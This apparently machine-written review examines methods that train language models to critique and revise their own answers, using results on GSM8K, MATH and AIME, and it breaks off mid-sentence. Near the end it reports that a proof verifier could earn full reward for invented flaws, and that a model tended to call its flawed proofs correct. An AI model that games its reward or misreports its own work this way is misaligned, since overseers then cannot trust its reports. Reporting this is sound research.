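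The 0.90-point difference is too small to rely on. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of problems alone. The evidence for a gain from revision is stronger, because it compares two answers by the same model to the same problems. Revision produced about 38 more correct answers. Even if it had changed the result on 200 problems, correcting 119 wrong answers and making 81 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 38 would be 2.7 standard errors above zero. The paper doesn't report how often revision made either kind of change, and a second training run might have given a somewhat different gain.

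On SVAMP, revision barely helped the critique-trained model, raising its accuracy from 46.8% to 47.0%. The model trained only on revised answers gained slightly more, going from 44.9% to 45.3%, and untrained Vicuna also gained 0.4 points. Critique training raised first-answer accuracy by 1.9 points over training on revised answers alone, but it did not make revision more useful.

The break-even rule from the first section may explain part of the difference, since the model already solved nearly half of SVAMP's problems. The results with 7,500 questions support this explanation, since revision added 1.75 points to a first-answer accuracy of 31.23%, less than it had added at 25.39%. But SVAMP also has different kinds of problems from GSM8K, and three results are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

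It is also unclear how revision helped on GSM8K. GPT-4's critique of the alarm-clock answer is largely a new solution with a verdict at the end. A model that imitates such critiques may be finding its mistakes, or it may be solving the problem again at greater length. The model trained on revised answers alone is a weak control, because it was never trained on critiques and had to write one from a prompt. A stronger control would have been a model trained to write a second, longer solution without being given the first.

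Lu and colleagues tried one other way of using extra computation, which was to have the model answer several times and take the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of the model trained only on revised answers from 24.49% to 25.70%. Revision after critique training produced a larger gain, at least on GSM8K.

For general conversation, the evidence comes from models that had also trained on their own output. GPT-4 compared their replies with those of the original Vicuna. Revising their replies raised the models' wins from 58 to 60 on a test of 80 requests, and from 115 to 121 on a test of 218. These gains are small, and GPT-4 had also written the training examples, so a model that had learned its style could have scored better for that reason alone.

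### Other teachers, more questions and other students

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the labeller removed nearly all of the benefit of revising. The gain from revision fell from 2.89 points to 0.38, or about five problems, while first-answer accuracy fell by only about half a point.

Zeng and colleagues' marking test suggests why. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 93.8% of wrong solutions, slightly more than GPT-4-Turbo did, but it accepted only 16.3% of right ones, against 69.5% for GPT-4-Turbo. It was marking nearly everything wrong. It located and explained the first error in 20.3% of wrong solutions, less than half of GPT-4-Turbo's share. With three marked examples added to the prompt, it accepted 59.7% of right solutions and flagged 65.7% of wrong ones. Verdicts that change this much with the prompt are poor training data. An and colleagues also rated nearly half of a sample of 20 corrections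 by GPT-3.5-Turbo as poor.

Since most of Vicuna's answers were wrong, a corpus of GPT-3.5 critiques would have contained more bad explanations than false alarms. A labeller that rejected every answer would be right about roughly five in six of Vicuna's GSM8K answers, but it would not give the student critiques that lead to the right revision.

Using 7,500 questions, roughly all of GSM8K's training set, improved first answers more than it improved revision. With that many questions, training on revised answers alone gave a score of 28.05%. Adding the critiques to the training data raised the score to 31.23%, and having the model revise its answers raised it to 32.98%. However, when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna in the ordinary way on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, it scored 35.70% without revision, better than the first stage of SELF. The SELF model overtook it only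 after further rounds of training on its own output. The method makes most sense where there are many questions but no reliable solutions.

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller and a stronger base model. They report these results after one round of self-training, so they do not isolate the first stage:

| Base model | Revised answers alone: first → revised | SELF: first → revised |
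|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 12.13% → 10.97% | 15.32% → 15.78% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.49% → 24.44% | 27.67% → 29.34% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 26.04% → 25.48% | 30.22% → 32.43% |

Revision lowered accuracy for all three models trained on revised answers alone and raised it for all three trained with SELF. That consistency is better evidence than any single row, particularly the first, where revision added only about six correct answers. The gain also grew with the strength of the base model, from 0.46 to 1.67 to 2.21 points. These figures suggest that stronger models are better at fixing their mistakes, and among models this weak, that seems to have outweighed having fewer mistakes to fix.

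All of these scores were low even in 2023. Vicuna v1.5 is built on Llama 2 7B, and An and colleagues got 52.6% from Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning it on about 32,000 worked solutions, without critiques. SELF used far fewer examples, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that SELF was tested on models with a lot of room for easy improvement.

### Does the feedback find 72% of wrong answers?

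Lu and colleagues also compared written feedback with a reward model's scores. They tested both on wrong answers to GSM8K's test questions, generated by the model trained only on revised answers. SELF's feedback identified 72% of these answers as wrong, while the reward model identified 24%. Vicuna reached 25.55% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning with that reward model, compared with 27.67% after one round of self-training with SELF. Lu and colleagues took these results as evidence that written feedback is more accurate than a score.

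The 72% is *h* from the first section, the share of wrong answers that the critic flags. The comparison doesn't report *f*, the share of right answers that the critic also flags, so the 72% is weak evidence of good judgement. A critic that labelled 72% of answers "incorrect" at random would also catch about 72% of the wrong ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 93.8% shows how easily a poor judge can get a high figure.

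Another part of the paper allows a rough estimate. Before the first round of self-training, the model judged its own revised answers to 4,000 new questions, of which 29.89% were right. It kept about 1,800, of which 44.10% were right. It must have kept about 794 of 1,196 right answers and 1,006 of 2,804 wrong ones, which means it rejected about 64% of its wrong answers and 34% of its right ones. Its judgments were clearly better than chance, but much weaker than a reader might assume from the 72% figure.

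The lower catch rate also fits the evidence that models are less likely to flag their own mistakes than those of other models, since the wrong answers behind the 72% figure came from a differently trained copy of Vicuna. This is only a hint, because the questions and the stage of training also differ.

We can estimate how well the model revised by putting these rates into the gain formula. First-answer accuracy was 25.39%, and revision added 2.89 percentage points. If the model flagged 64% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, it must have corrected between 6% and 24% of the wrong answers it flagged. The lower figure applies if it never spoiled a right answer it had flagged, and the higher one if it always did.

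The reward model's 24% is a different kind of measurement. SELF's critic labels a single answer "correct" or "incorrect". A reward model only gives a number, and Lu and colleagues counted it as right when it scored a wrong answer below a correct one. Random scores would pass that test half the time. If that description is accurate, the reward model scored the wrong answer higher in about three cases out of four, which suggests a problem with this reward model or with how it was measured. The result is not good evidence about scores in general, which did better than written critiques at picking summaries in Saunders and colleagues' tests.

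SELF's verdicts were useful because Vicuna got so few answers right to begin with. Current models get most answers right. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats GSM8K as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the leading models, which score about 96% to 98%. If a model got 97 of every 100 answers right, a critic that rejected 34% of right answers would question 33 of those 97 while catching two of the three wrong ones.

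## What a teacher-written corpus must contain

SELF's critiques helped when GPT-4 wrote them but barely helped when GPT-3.5 did, so their content matters. A critique can include, for example, a list of faults, advice and a score. Researchers also choose whose answers the teacher criticises and which critiques to discard. Later work tested several of these choices separately.

### Weaknesses, suggestions and scores

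In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of mostly general requests for a method they called Self-Refinement Tuning. Tulu2-7B, an open chatbot, answered 25,000 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then described each answer's weaknesses, suggested improvements, gave a score from 1 to 10 and wrote a better version. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo gave Tulu2-7B's answers an average score of 5.42 and its own first revisions 6.93. One round of revision was enough, since three more rounds never raised the average above 7.04.

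The researchers dropped examples that lacked one of the parts or whose revision scored lower than the original answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answer and the revision independently, because when its own earlier advice was included, it sometimes scored the revision higher whether or not it was better. About 22,000 examples remained.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu2 models of three sizes on this corpus. They also trained the 13B model on versions with parts of the feedback removed. The win rate below is the share of 805 requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

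| What Tulu2-13B trained on | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No critique training | 78.9% |
| Revisions alone | 84.2% |
| First answers and revisions, without any feedback | 83.6% |
| Full feedback without weaknesses | 85.5% |
| Full feedback without suggestions | 85.9% |
| Full feedback without scores | 87.6% |
| Full feedback | 88.7% |

Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's revisions accounts for 5.3 points of the improvement, and the feedback adds another 4.5. In SELF, too, most of the gain came from imitating a better model's answers. Learning to write a first answer and then a revision, with no critique in between, was no better than learning to write the revision directly.

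Each win rate has a standard error of a little over one point. The results therefore support keeping the feedback as a whole, and probably both the weaknesses and the suggestions, but they aren't precise enough to determine whether the weaknesses or the suggestions matter more, or whether the scores matter at all. The models learned to score answers reasonably well. Their scores agreed with people's preferences between two answers in 72% to 74% of 500 cases, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

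In the notation used for SELF, the loss for one example is:

loss = −[ log P(y | x) + log P(c | x, y) + log P(y′ | x, y, c) ]

SELF's loss also has the second and third terms, but SELF avoids the first because it trains the model to reproduce a flawed answer, in this case Tulu2-7B's. No term in Hu and colleagues' loss trains the model to write the improved answer straight away. In effect, the model learns to answer like Tulu2-7B and then improve on that answer, and even the 70B model practises on a 7B model's first attempts. Their main results come from evaluating the revised answers, so they don't show whether first answers got better or worse.

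This also affects their comparison of revision with selection. GPT-4 preferred a model's single revised answer to the best of its 16 first answers, chosen by the model's own scores, 55.4% of the time for the 7B model and 61.7% for the 70B model. Saunders and colleagues had found selection at least as useful as critiques. But here the model could select only from first answers. Training had pushed those towards Tulu2-7B's answers, while the revisions imitated GPT-4 Turbo's.

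The gains were much smaller on mathematics. The 13B model's GSM8K score rose from 46.0% to 48.2%, and the 70B model's fell from 73.0% to 72.3%. Style and length may explain part of the improvement on open-ended requests, since the teacher and the judge were both versions of GPT-4. In a harder comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, the 70B model's win rate rose from 9.6% to 20.2%, but its answers also became 60% longer.

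Higher-scoring revisions made better training data. When the researchers trained models on 2,000 revisions that had scored 6, 7 or 8, the win rate rose with the score at all three model sizes.

### Reading critiques instead of writing them

A model trained with Self-Refinement Tuning learns from critiques and also gets a second attempt at each answer. *Critique-Guided Distillation* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) removed the second attempt, so at test time the model reads only the question and answers once. To create the training data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 100,000 web questions from the WebInstruct collection, and Llama 3.3 70B criticised and revised the answers. The smaller model then learned to write the revision (y′) after reading the question (x), its own answer (y) and the critique (c). The loss is −log P(y′ | x, y, c), which is one of the three terms in SELF's loss,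 used on its own.

The model therefore trains with help that it won't have later. It still did better than a control model that learned the teacher's revisions from the questions alone:

| What Llama 3.1 8B trained on | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| Question → revision | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Question, first answer and critique → revision | 46.9% | 36.7% |

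About 2 points of the 3.2-point lead in mathematics came from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems, where the models' 10-point difference amounts to four problems. But when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions from the mathematics collection MetaMathQA, the lead was 3.6 points, with no contribution from AMC23. They also trained a version that was given the first answer without a critique. It scored lower on several of the harder tests, so the critique seems to help even when the model never writes one.

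It is less clear why the method works. The paper tries to prove that reading the critique brings the model's predictions closer to the target answers even before training. The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. But for a fixed target, this implies the reverse, that predictions made without the critique are, on average, at least as close as those made with it. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

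### Whose mistakes the teacher corrects

A teacher can criticise mistakes made by the student or taken from another source. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 wrong arithmetic solutions by OpenAI's large Codex model with 50 by the small LLaMA-7B. More than half of the errors in each group were miscalculations. Codex's next most common error was an algebraic slip, such as forgetting to change a sign when adding brackets, while LLaMA's was miscopying a number or symbol from an earlier step. Corrections of Codex's solutions would therefore give LLaMA little practice at fixing some of its own typical errors.

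Their method, TriPosT, builds each correction on the student's own attempt:

1. LLaMA-7B tries to solve a problem.
2. A larger model or a program finds the first wrong step and explains the error.
3. Codex rewrites the solution from that step onwards and leaves the earlier steps alone.

Keeping the earlier steps prevents Codex from substituting its own solution. The researchers discarded attempts that never reached the right answer. They then trained LLaMA on the rest and repeated the process with the improved model, for three rounds in all. The corpus was small, with 191 to 550 training questions for each of four tasks.

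| What LLaMA-7B trained on | Arithmetic | Word sorting | Dates | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct worked solutions | 16.8% | 28.5% | 29.9% | 45.8% |
| The same, then corrections of a larger model's attempts | 11.7% | 19.3% | 24.7% | 41.7% |
| The same, then one round of TriPosT | 17.2% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| The same, then three rounds of TriPosT | 22.5% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 48.4% |

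Training on corrections of a larger model's attempts lowered accuracy on every task. One round of TriPosT, the fairest comparison, scored about 3 to 9 points higher. TriPosT needed further rounds to clearly outperform training on ordinary worked solutions, and most of that advantage disappeared with the stronger Llama 2 7B.

A student model does not always need to train on its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues' 13B and 70B models improved by training on the mistakes of a 7B model from the same family, though most of the benefit appeared on open-ended requests. Mistakes unlike the student's own may do more harm in arithmetic, where a single wrong step makes the answer wrong.

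Most of TriPosT's successes came on the first attempt. The final model solved 22.5% of arithmetic problems, 20.8% on the first attempt and 1.7% by revising. In logical deduction, it solved more by revising (8.9%), but its first-attempt accuracy was only 39.6%, lower than after training on worked solutions.

The share of corrections in the training examples strongly affected how often the model revised. When corrections made up 20% of the logical deduction examples, the model tried to revise 0.6% of its answers and scored 52.6%. At 70%, it tried to revise 59.5% and scored 45.6%, partly because it changed right answers to wrong ones. This supports the concern that a corpus like SELF's, where most verdicts were probably "incorrect", teaches a model to find fault too readily.

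The best version of TriPosT used every correction and every correct attempt, in whatever proportion they occurred. It scored 57.0% on logical deduction and 68.8% on a small test of date questions, but it rarely revised its answers. Yu and colleagues concluded that learning to write useful feedback and act on it is harder than learning to answer correctly.

They also tried leaving the flawed attempts out of the loss, as SELF does. This worked less well than keeping them and giving the feedback and corrections 1.5 times the normal weight. Imitating the flawed attempts may do little harm when they are the student's own, because the student already tends to write that way.

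### Checking critiques by using them

In SELF, GPT-4 had to find errors without knowing the right answer. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, gave their teacher, GPT-4o, much more help. Their AutoMathCritique procedure starts with 14,973 questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama 3 8B produced flawed solutions in three ways, each of which gave GPT-4o different information:

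| How Llama 3 8B produced the flawed solution | What GPT-4o saw besides the solution |
|---|---|
| It sampled solutions until one was wrong | A correct solution |
| It rewrote a correct solution from a chosen step, with more randomness | A correct solution and the step where the error probably began |
| It inserted a common kind of mistake and continued to an answer | The location and details of the mistake |

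GPT-4o checked the steps up to the first error and explained what was wrong. It also critiqued correct solutions without any help, and the researchers kept those critiques only if GPT-4o marked every step as correct.

Llama used each critique of a flawed solution to revise that solution ten times, and the critique stayed in the corpus only if more than three of the revisions were right. If one right revision had been enough, more critiques would have passed because Llama happened to solve the problem without using the critique. The final corpus has 76,321 solutions with critiques. Human checkers rated 1.2% of a sample of 500 as low quality.

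This filter does not distinguish a good diagnosis from a critique that gives away the answer. In one example from the paper, the problem is to count the positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20. The solution incorrectly simplifies this to (x + 2)² < 16 and gives 5 as the answer. The critique corrects the right-hand side to 20 but also includes the correct count, 2. A model could copy the 2 without correcting the inequality.

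Xi and colleagues used the corpus to train separate critic models. The model that answered the questions, another copy of Llama 3 8B, had learned to revise from 8,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. These were its results with different critics:

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None, first answers only | 54.8% | 17.2% |
| Trained 8B critic | 63.3% | 24.3% |
| Trained 70B critic | 76.9% | 33.9% |
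| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.5% | 40.0% |

The paper reports a "helpfulness" of 31.0% for the 8B critic on GSM8K. If this means that the answering model corrected 31.0% of its wrong answers, it corrected its answers to 14.0% of all problems. The net gain was only 8.5 points, so revision must also have made correct answers wrong on about 5.5% of problems. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 27.0% corrected and 2.3% made wrong.

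As a comparison, the researchers removed the critiques from the 8,000 revision examples and trained a model to go straight from a wrong solution to a right one. Revising raised this model's accuracy from 54.2% to 60.1% on GSM8K and from 18.1% to 24.2% on MATH. The 8B critic's advantage was therefore about three points on GSM8K and almost zero on MATH. The advantage was larger when each model answered five times and the most common answer counted. Accuracy was then 75.4% with the critic against 67.2% without it on GSM8K, and 30.7% against 26.1% on MATH. The comparison is still biased in the critic's favour, because the critic is an additional model with its own much larger training set.

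The position of the critique also affected scores. Xi and colleagues inserted comments after individual steps in 4,000 MATH solutions so that one model could check its work as it went. This model scored 24.9%, compared with 21.1% for a model that corrected whole solutions and 27.2% for a model with a separate critic.

The critic was more useful for producing training data than for improving answers at test time. In each of three rounds, the answering model tried every training question up to ten times. The researchers checked its attempts against known answers, and the critic explained the errors in the wrong ones so that the model could revise them. The model then trained on its correct first answers and correct revisions. Because the critic saw only wrong answers, it could not make correct answers wrong. After this training, the model's first answers scored 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH,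 compared with 64.6% and 20.2% without the critic in the process. Using the critic at test time as well added only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

The critic helped mainly by producing correct solutions to hard questions, which the model seldom solved by itself. Some of the benefit may have come from giving those questions more attempts. Several revisions based on one critique worked nearly as well as revisions based on several critiques, with 73.8% on GSM8K and 31.6% on MATH.

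### Critiques that lead to better revisions

Xi and colleagues used the success of revisions to decide which critiques to keep. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used it to train the critic directly, in a method called RCO. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer makes five revisions from each critique. Qwen 2.5 72B compares every revision with the original, once in each order. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the critique's utility, U(c). Training moves the critic towards the distribution

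p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(U(c) / β)

where p(c) is the probability that the original critic gave to the critique, and β controls how strongly utility counts. If β were 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.9 would become about 2.7 times as likely, relative to one with a utility of 0.4, as it was before.

For comparison, the researchers had Qwen judge the critiques themselves and trained another critic on its preferences. These are the results with Llama 3 8B as the critic, averaged over five answering models:

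| Source of feedback | Revisions preferred to first answers | GSM8K after revision | MATH after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model simply revises | 72.6% | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8% | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Critic trained on the success of revisions | 84.3% | 71.0% | 32.3% |

The two trained critics also differed in training algorithm, so the last two rows don't perfectly isolate the effect of the reward. Three of the five answering models were from the older Llama 2 family, so the critic may have helped by solving problems for them. Still, the two trained critics ranked in the same order for all four other critic models on the overall share of preferred revisions.

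Human evaluation confirmed that a critique can look good without being useful. Evaluators preferred the RCO critic's critiques in 38.0% of cases and the preference-trained critic's in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% against 27.0%. In dialogue tasks, evaluators preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques, which tended to analyse the answer thoroughly but say little about how to change it.

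Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found the same for writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, yet the revisions hardly improved when the same model made them. They trained an 8B critic with a reward that asks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision follows it, and whether that weakness improves. They then varied only the feedback given to Qwen3-8B, whose first answers scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark:

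| Feedback | Gain from revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, prompted | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this answer | +2.78 |

Replacing a critique with one written for a different answer is the cleanest test of whether a critique's content matters, because the style and length stay the same. These mismatched critiques gave worse results than no critique. About a third of the full gain came simply from revising, and the rest depended on feedback that fit the answer.

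### Which teacher, and how many examples

In mathematics and logic, a model that can solve the problems is usually the better teacher. This fits SELF's results with GPT-3.5 and the gap between Xi and colleagues' 8B and 70B critics. But a newer model is not always a better labeller. While building TriPosT, Yu and colleagues found ChatGPT less effective than older OpenAI models at producing useful feedback. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained models only to write critiques, 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o gave better average results than 100,000 by Llama 3.3 70B.

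For writing, how well the critic fits the student may matter more than the critic's size. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each to help a different model, then used each copy to create training data for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised its score by 3.63 points, while those trained for a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Llama model raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. A corpus written for one student is therefore still useful for another, but less so.

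RCO was less sensitive to the model that compared the revisions. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 72B, two smaller evaluators and even the untrained critic gave similar results, and only PairRM, the least accurate judge, gave clearly worse ones. Deciding which of two answers is better is easier than explaining what is wrong with one.

There is no agreed minimum size for a corpus. TriPosT used a few hundred questions per task, and Critique-Guided Distillation used 100,000. In Self-Refinement Tuning, performance rose almost steadily as the corpus grew to 22,000 examples, and the 70B model gained more from the extra data than the 13B model. RCO needs fewer answers but far more computation per answer. Its 8,000 answers require 160,000 revisions and 320,000 comparisons for each critic. A smaller version with two critiques per answer and one revision per critique still did better than training on preferred critiques.

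## Critiques the model writes itself, checked against known answers

Many training questions in mathematics and programming come with a known answer or a set of tests. A model can use such questions to write its own critique corpus, because a program can throw out the examples that fail. This is a form of rejection sampling, which means generating many outputs and keeping only those that pass a check:

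1. The model answers a question.
2. The same model critiques its answer and, if it finds a fault, writes a revised one.
3. A program compares the outcome with the known answer and discards the example if they disagree.
4. The model trains on the examples that are left.

No person or stronger model has to write anything. The model's critiques can even be poor on average, as long as some succeed and the program can identify those.

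### What the check leaves out

The program can check either the critique's verdict or the revised answer. A correct verdict is weak evidence of a good critique, because the model may have guessed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read the reasoning of a weak judge model and marked 30% to 75% of its correct rejections as "lucky", because the model had not done the work needed to justify them.

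A revised answer that matches the known one is better evidence of a good critique than a correct verdict, because a number is harder to guess. One correct revision can still be luck, so Xi and colleagues required several, but the methods below generally keep an example after one.

Neither check covers the reasoning. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic model rejected the reasoning in 181 of 195 solutions whose final answers were right, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. This shows that a right answer can come with bad reasoning, but the researchers assembled these solutions for their study, so the figure doesn't indicate how common the problem is elsewhere.

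The reasons a critique gives also matter for training. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports an experiment that reduced critiques to either a quotation of the faulty step or an explanation of the fault, and measured how each changed a small model's predictions. The quotation helped to locate the error, while the explanation moved the predictions towards a correction. A corpus with correct verdicts but confused explanations might therefore teach a model to notice mistakes without teaching it to fix them.

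### Self-Critique Fine-Tuning

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models often stop to check themselves with phrases like "Wait" or "Let me double check", but many of these checks change nothing. The paper calls its remedy Self-Critique Fine-Tuning.

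The model answers a question x with y and then writes a critique c, which says whether y is right and ends with a final answer of its own. In the terms used here, c is a critique and a revision in one text. The filter has two cases in which it keeps an example:

- y is right and c is right
- y is wrong and c is right

Together they require only that the answer at the end of c match the known one. As written, the filter would even accept a critique that calls a correct answer wrong, then solves the problem again and reaches the same answer.

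The loss is

loss = −log P(c | x, y)

This looks like the first term of SELF's loss, but here c contains a full solution as well as an assessment. As in SELF, the model's first answer serves only as input.

The paper's sample critique shows what can pass the check against known answers. In the problem, a tangent AB and a line ACD run from a point A to a circle, with AC : AB = 2 : 3. Triangle ABC has an area of 20, and the question asks for the area of triangle CBD. The first answer correctly states that AC : CD = 4 : 5. The two triangles have the same height, so CBD is larger, with an area of 20 × 5/4 = 25. But the first answer gives the area as 20 × 4/5 = 16.

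The critique reworks the problem and reaches 25. It faults the first solution for taking the ratio to be 4/5, "but in reality, the ratio of AC to CD is 4:5", which is the same ratio. The first solution's mistake was to invert the ratio. The critique never quite identifies this error, although it does include the correct point that CBD should be larger than ABC. GPT-4's critique of the alarm-clock answer had the same weakness.

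Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen models on solutions by its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same number of its own correct solutions. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, including a later stage of reinforcement learning:

| Test | Untrained | Own correct solutions | Own critiques | Own critiques, then reinforcement learning |
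|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.6% | 57.9% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% | 40.2% | 45.4% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 | 91.9% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.1% | 48.5% | 48.7% | 57.0% |
| Average | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% | 65.1% |

All of these are first answers. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH collection, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

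On AIME 2024, training on critiques beat training on correct solutions by 2.3 points, or about two-thirds of a problem. On AIME 2025 the lead was 5.2 points, or about one and a half problems. The researchers averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but not in which 30 problems were on the test. The 14B model also did better with critique training, averaging 69.8%, compared with 68.6% after training on correct solutions and 68.1% before either. Critique training raised the 1.5B model's score only from 42.0% to 42.5%, and that of DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model already trained with reinforcement learning, from 47.2% to 47.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models this small may lack the capacity to learn from their own critiques.

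They also varied the mixture of critiques. The best average, 61.7%, came from 1,000 critiques of wrong answers and 500 of right ones. The other mixtures, which had from zero to 3,000 critiques of right answers, all scored between 60.2% and 60.8%, with no clear trend. The 2:1 mixture's lead may therefore be due to chance.

### Own critiques or a stronger model's

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the 7B model on critiques written by DeepSeek-R1. Both copies scored 60.2% on AIME 2024. The copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the other copy solved 86.7%, a difference of one problem. Critiques from the stronger model therefore improved first answers little, if at all.

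A second test measured critique itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an older model, solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and each version of the 7B model then critiqued and revised its solutions. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of problems:

| Critic | Wrong answers mended | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Trained on its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
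| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Trained on its own critiques, then by reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The order is plausible, but the first two trained critics differ by only two problems. All the totals are also oddly low, since the untrained model solves about 17 of these problems from scratch and the trained ones solve 18 or 19. Each critic would apparently have done better to ignore the older model's solution and answer the question itself, though training reduced the difference. The test also doesn't measure how well the models judge their own answers, because they revised answers written by another model.

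### Counting reflection words

Wang and colleagues report that training also made the model's self-checking more effective. Their measure is the effective reflection ratio. It counts words and phrases that signal reflection, such as "wait", and gives the share of them that occur in correct answers:

ratio = (reflection words in correct answers) / (reflection words in all answers)

The ratio counts a reflection as effective if the final answer is right, regardless of what the reflection did. A "wait" that changes nothing can therefore count as effective, while one that repairs a real mistake counts as ineffective if a later error makes the answer wrong.

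The ratio also rises automatically with accuracy. It would equal accuracy if right and wrong answers contained equally many reflection words on average, but in practice wrong answers contain more. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7B model had an accuracy of 55.6% and a ratio of 0.26, so its wrong answers contained on average about 3.6 times as many reflection words as its right ones. Critique training raised accuracy to 60.2% and the ratio to 0.38. If wrong answers had still contained 3.6 times as many reflection words, the higher accuracy alone would have raised the ratio to about 0.30.

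The rest of the increase means that wrong answers now contained about 2.5 times as many reflection words as right ones. The model may have spent less effort on checking that didn't help, or it may just have given up sooner on problems it couldn't solve. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.40 even though accuracy rose slightly.

### Checking the reasons as well

The reinforcement-learning stage does assess the content of reflections. The model writes eight solutions to each competition problem, and GPT-4o reads the reasoning and scores its reflections from 0 to 10. Its instructions give five criteria: a reflection should judge the earlier step correctly, propose a way forward, say exactly where the error is, involve real verification, and add something new. If the model calls a correct step wrong or approves a wrong one, the score cannot exceed 2. Training then favours solutions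 with higher rewards.

This raised the 7B model's average from 61.7% to 65.1%, and DeepScaleR's from 47.3% to 50.7%. On DeepScaleR, rewarding only correct final answers or only good reflections left AIME 2024 accuracy at around 42% to 44% during training, while rewarding both raised it to a peak of nearly 49%. Starting from the critique-trained model also led to higher scores than starting from the original model or one trained on correct solutions.

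The gain made the method dependent on an outside model, GPT-4o, to work out whether each step was right. Checking against known answers had needed no such model, but it covered only the final result.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, showed more directly the problem with rewarding only the verdict. They trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. It could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed.

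The researchers then had mathematicians rate whether the problems reported in the verifier's critiques were real and justified its scores, and trained a second model to give the same ratings. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, the average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate. The second model's ratings were used both to reward the verifier and to measure the improvement, so some of the increase may come from critiques that it rated too highly.

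Shao and colleagues applied the same two checks to self-feedback. When they prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In training, they therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the model's assessment of it. The model received the assessment reward only if its score was accurate and the problems it stated were real, so it got more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it.

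In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger model's answers. They kept a critique only if the larger model's revision was correct and the critique also met a rubric for relevance and usefulness, which was meant to remove vague or irrelevant critiques.

### Revising when the outcome is known

*Self-Distillation Zero* goes further in the other direction and does without a written diagnosis. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, built their corpus from 10,000 questions in mathematics, and another from programming questions. The model answered each question once, and about half the answers were right. A program checked each one and added a control phrase after it:

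- after a right answer, "Let me rephrase the above solution."
- after a wrong answer, "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over."

The model continued from the phrase three times, and the researchers kept the continuations that ended in the right answer. This process generated 40,000 texts in all and yielded 6,000 examples, each with a question (x), a first answer (y), a control phrase (p) and a revision (y′).

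The loss has two terms:

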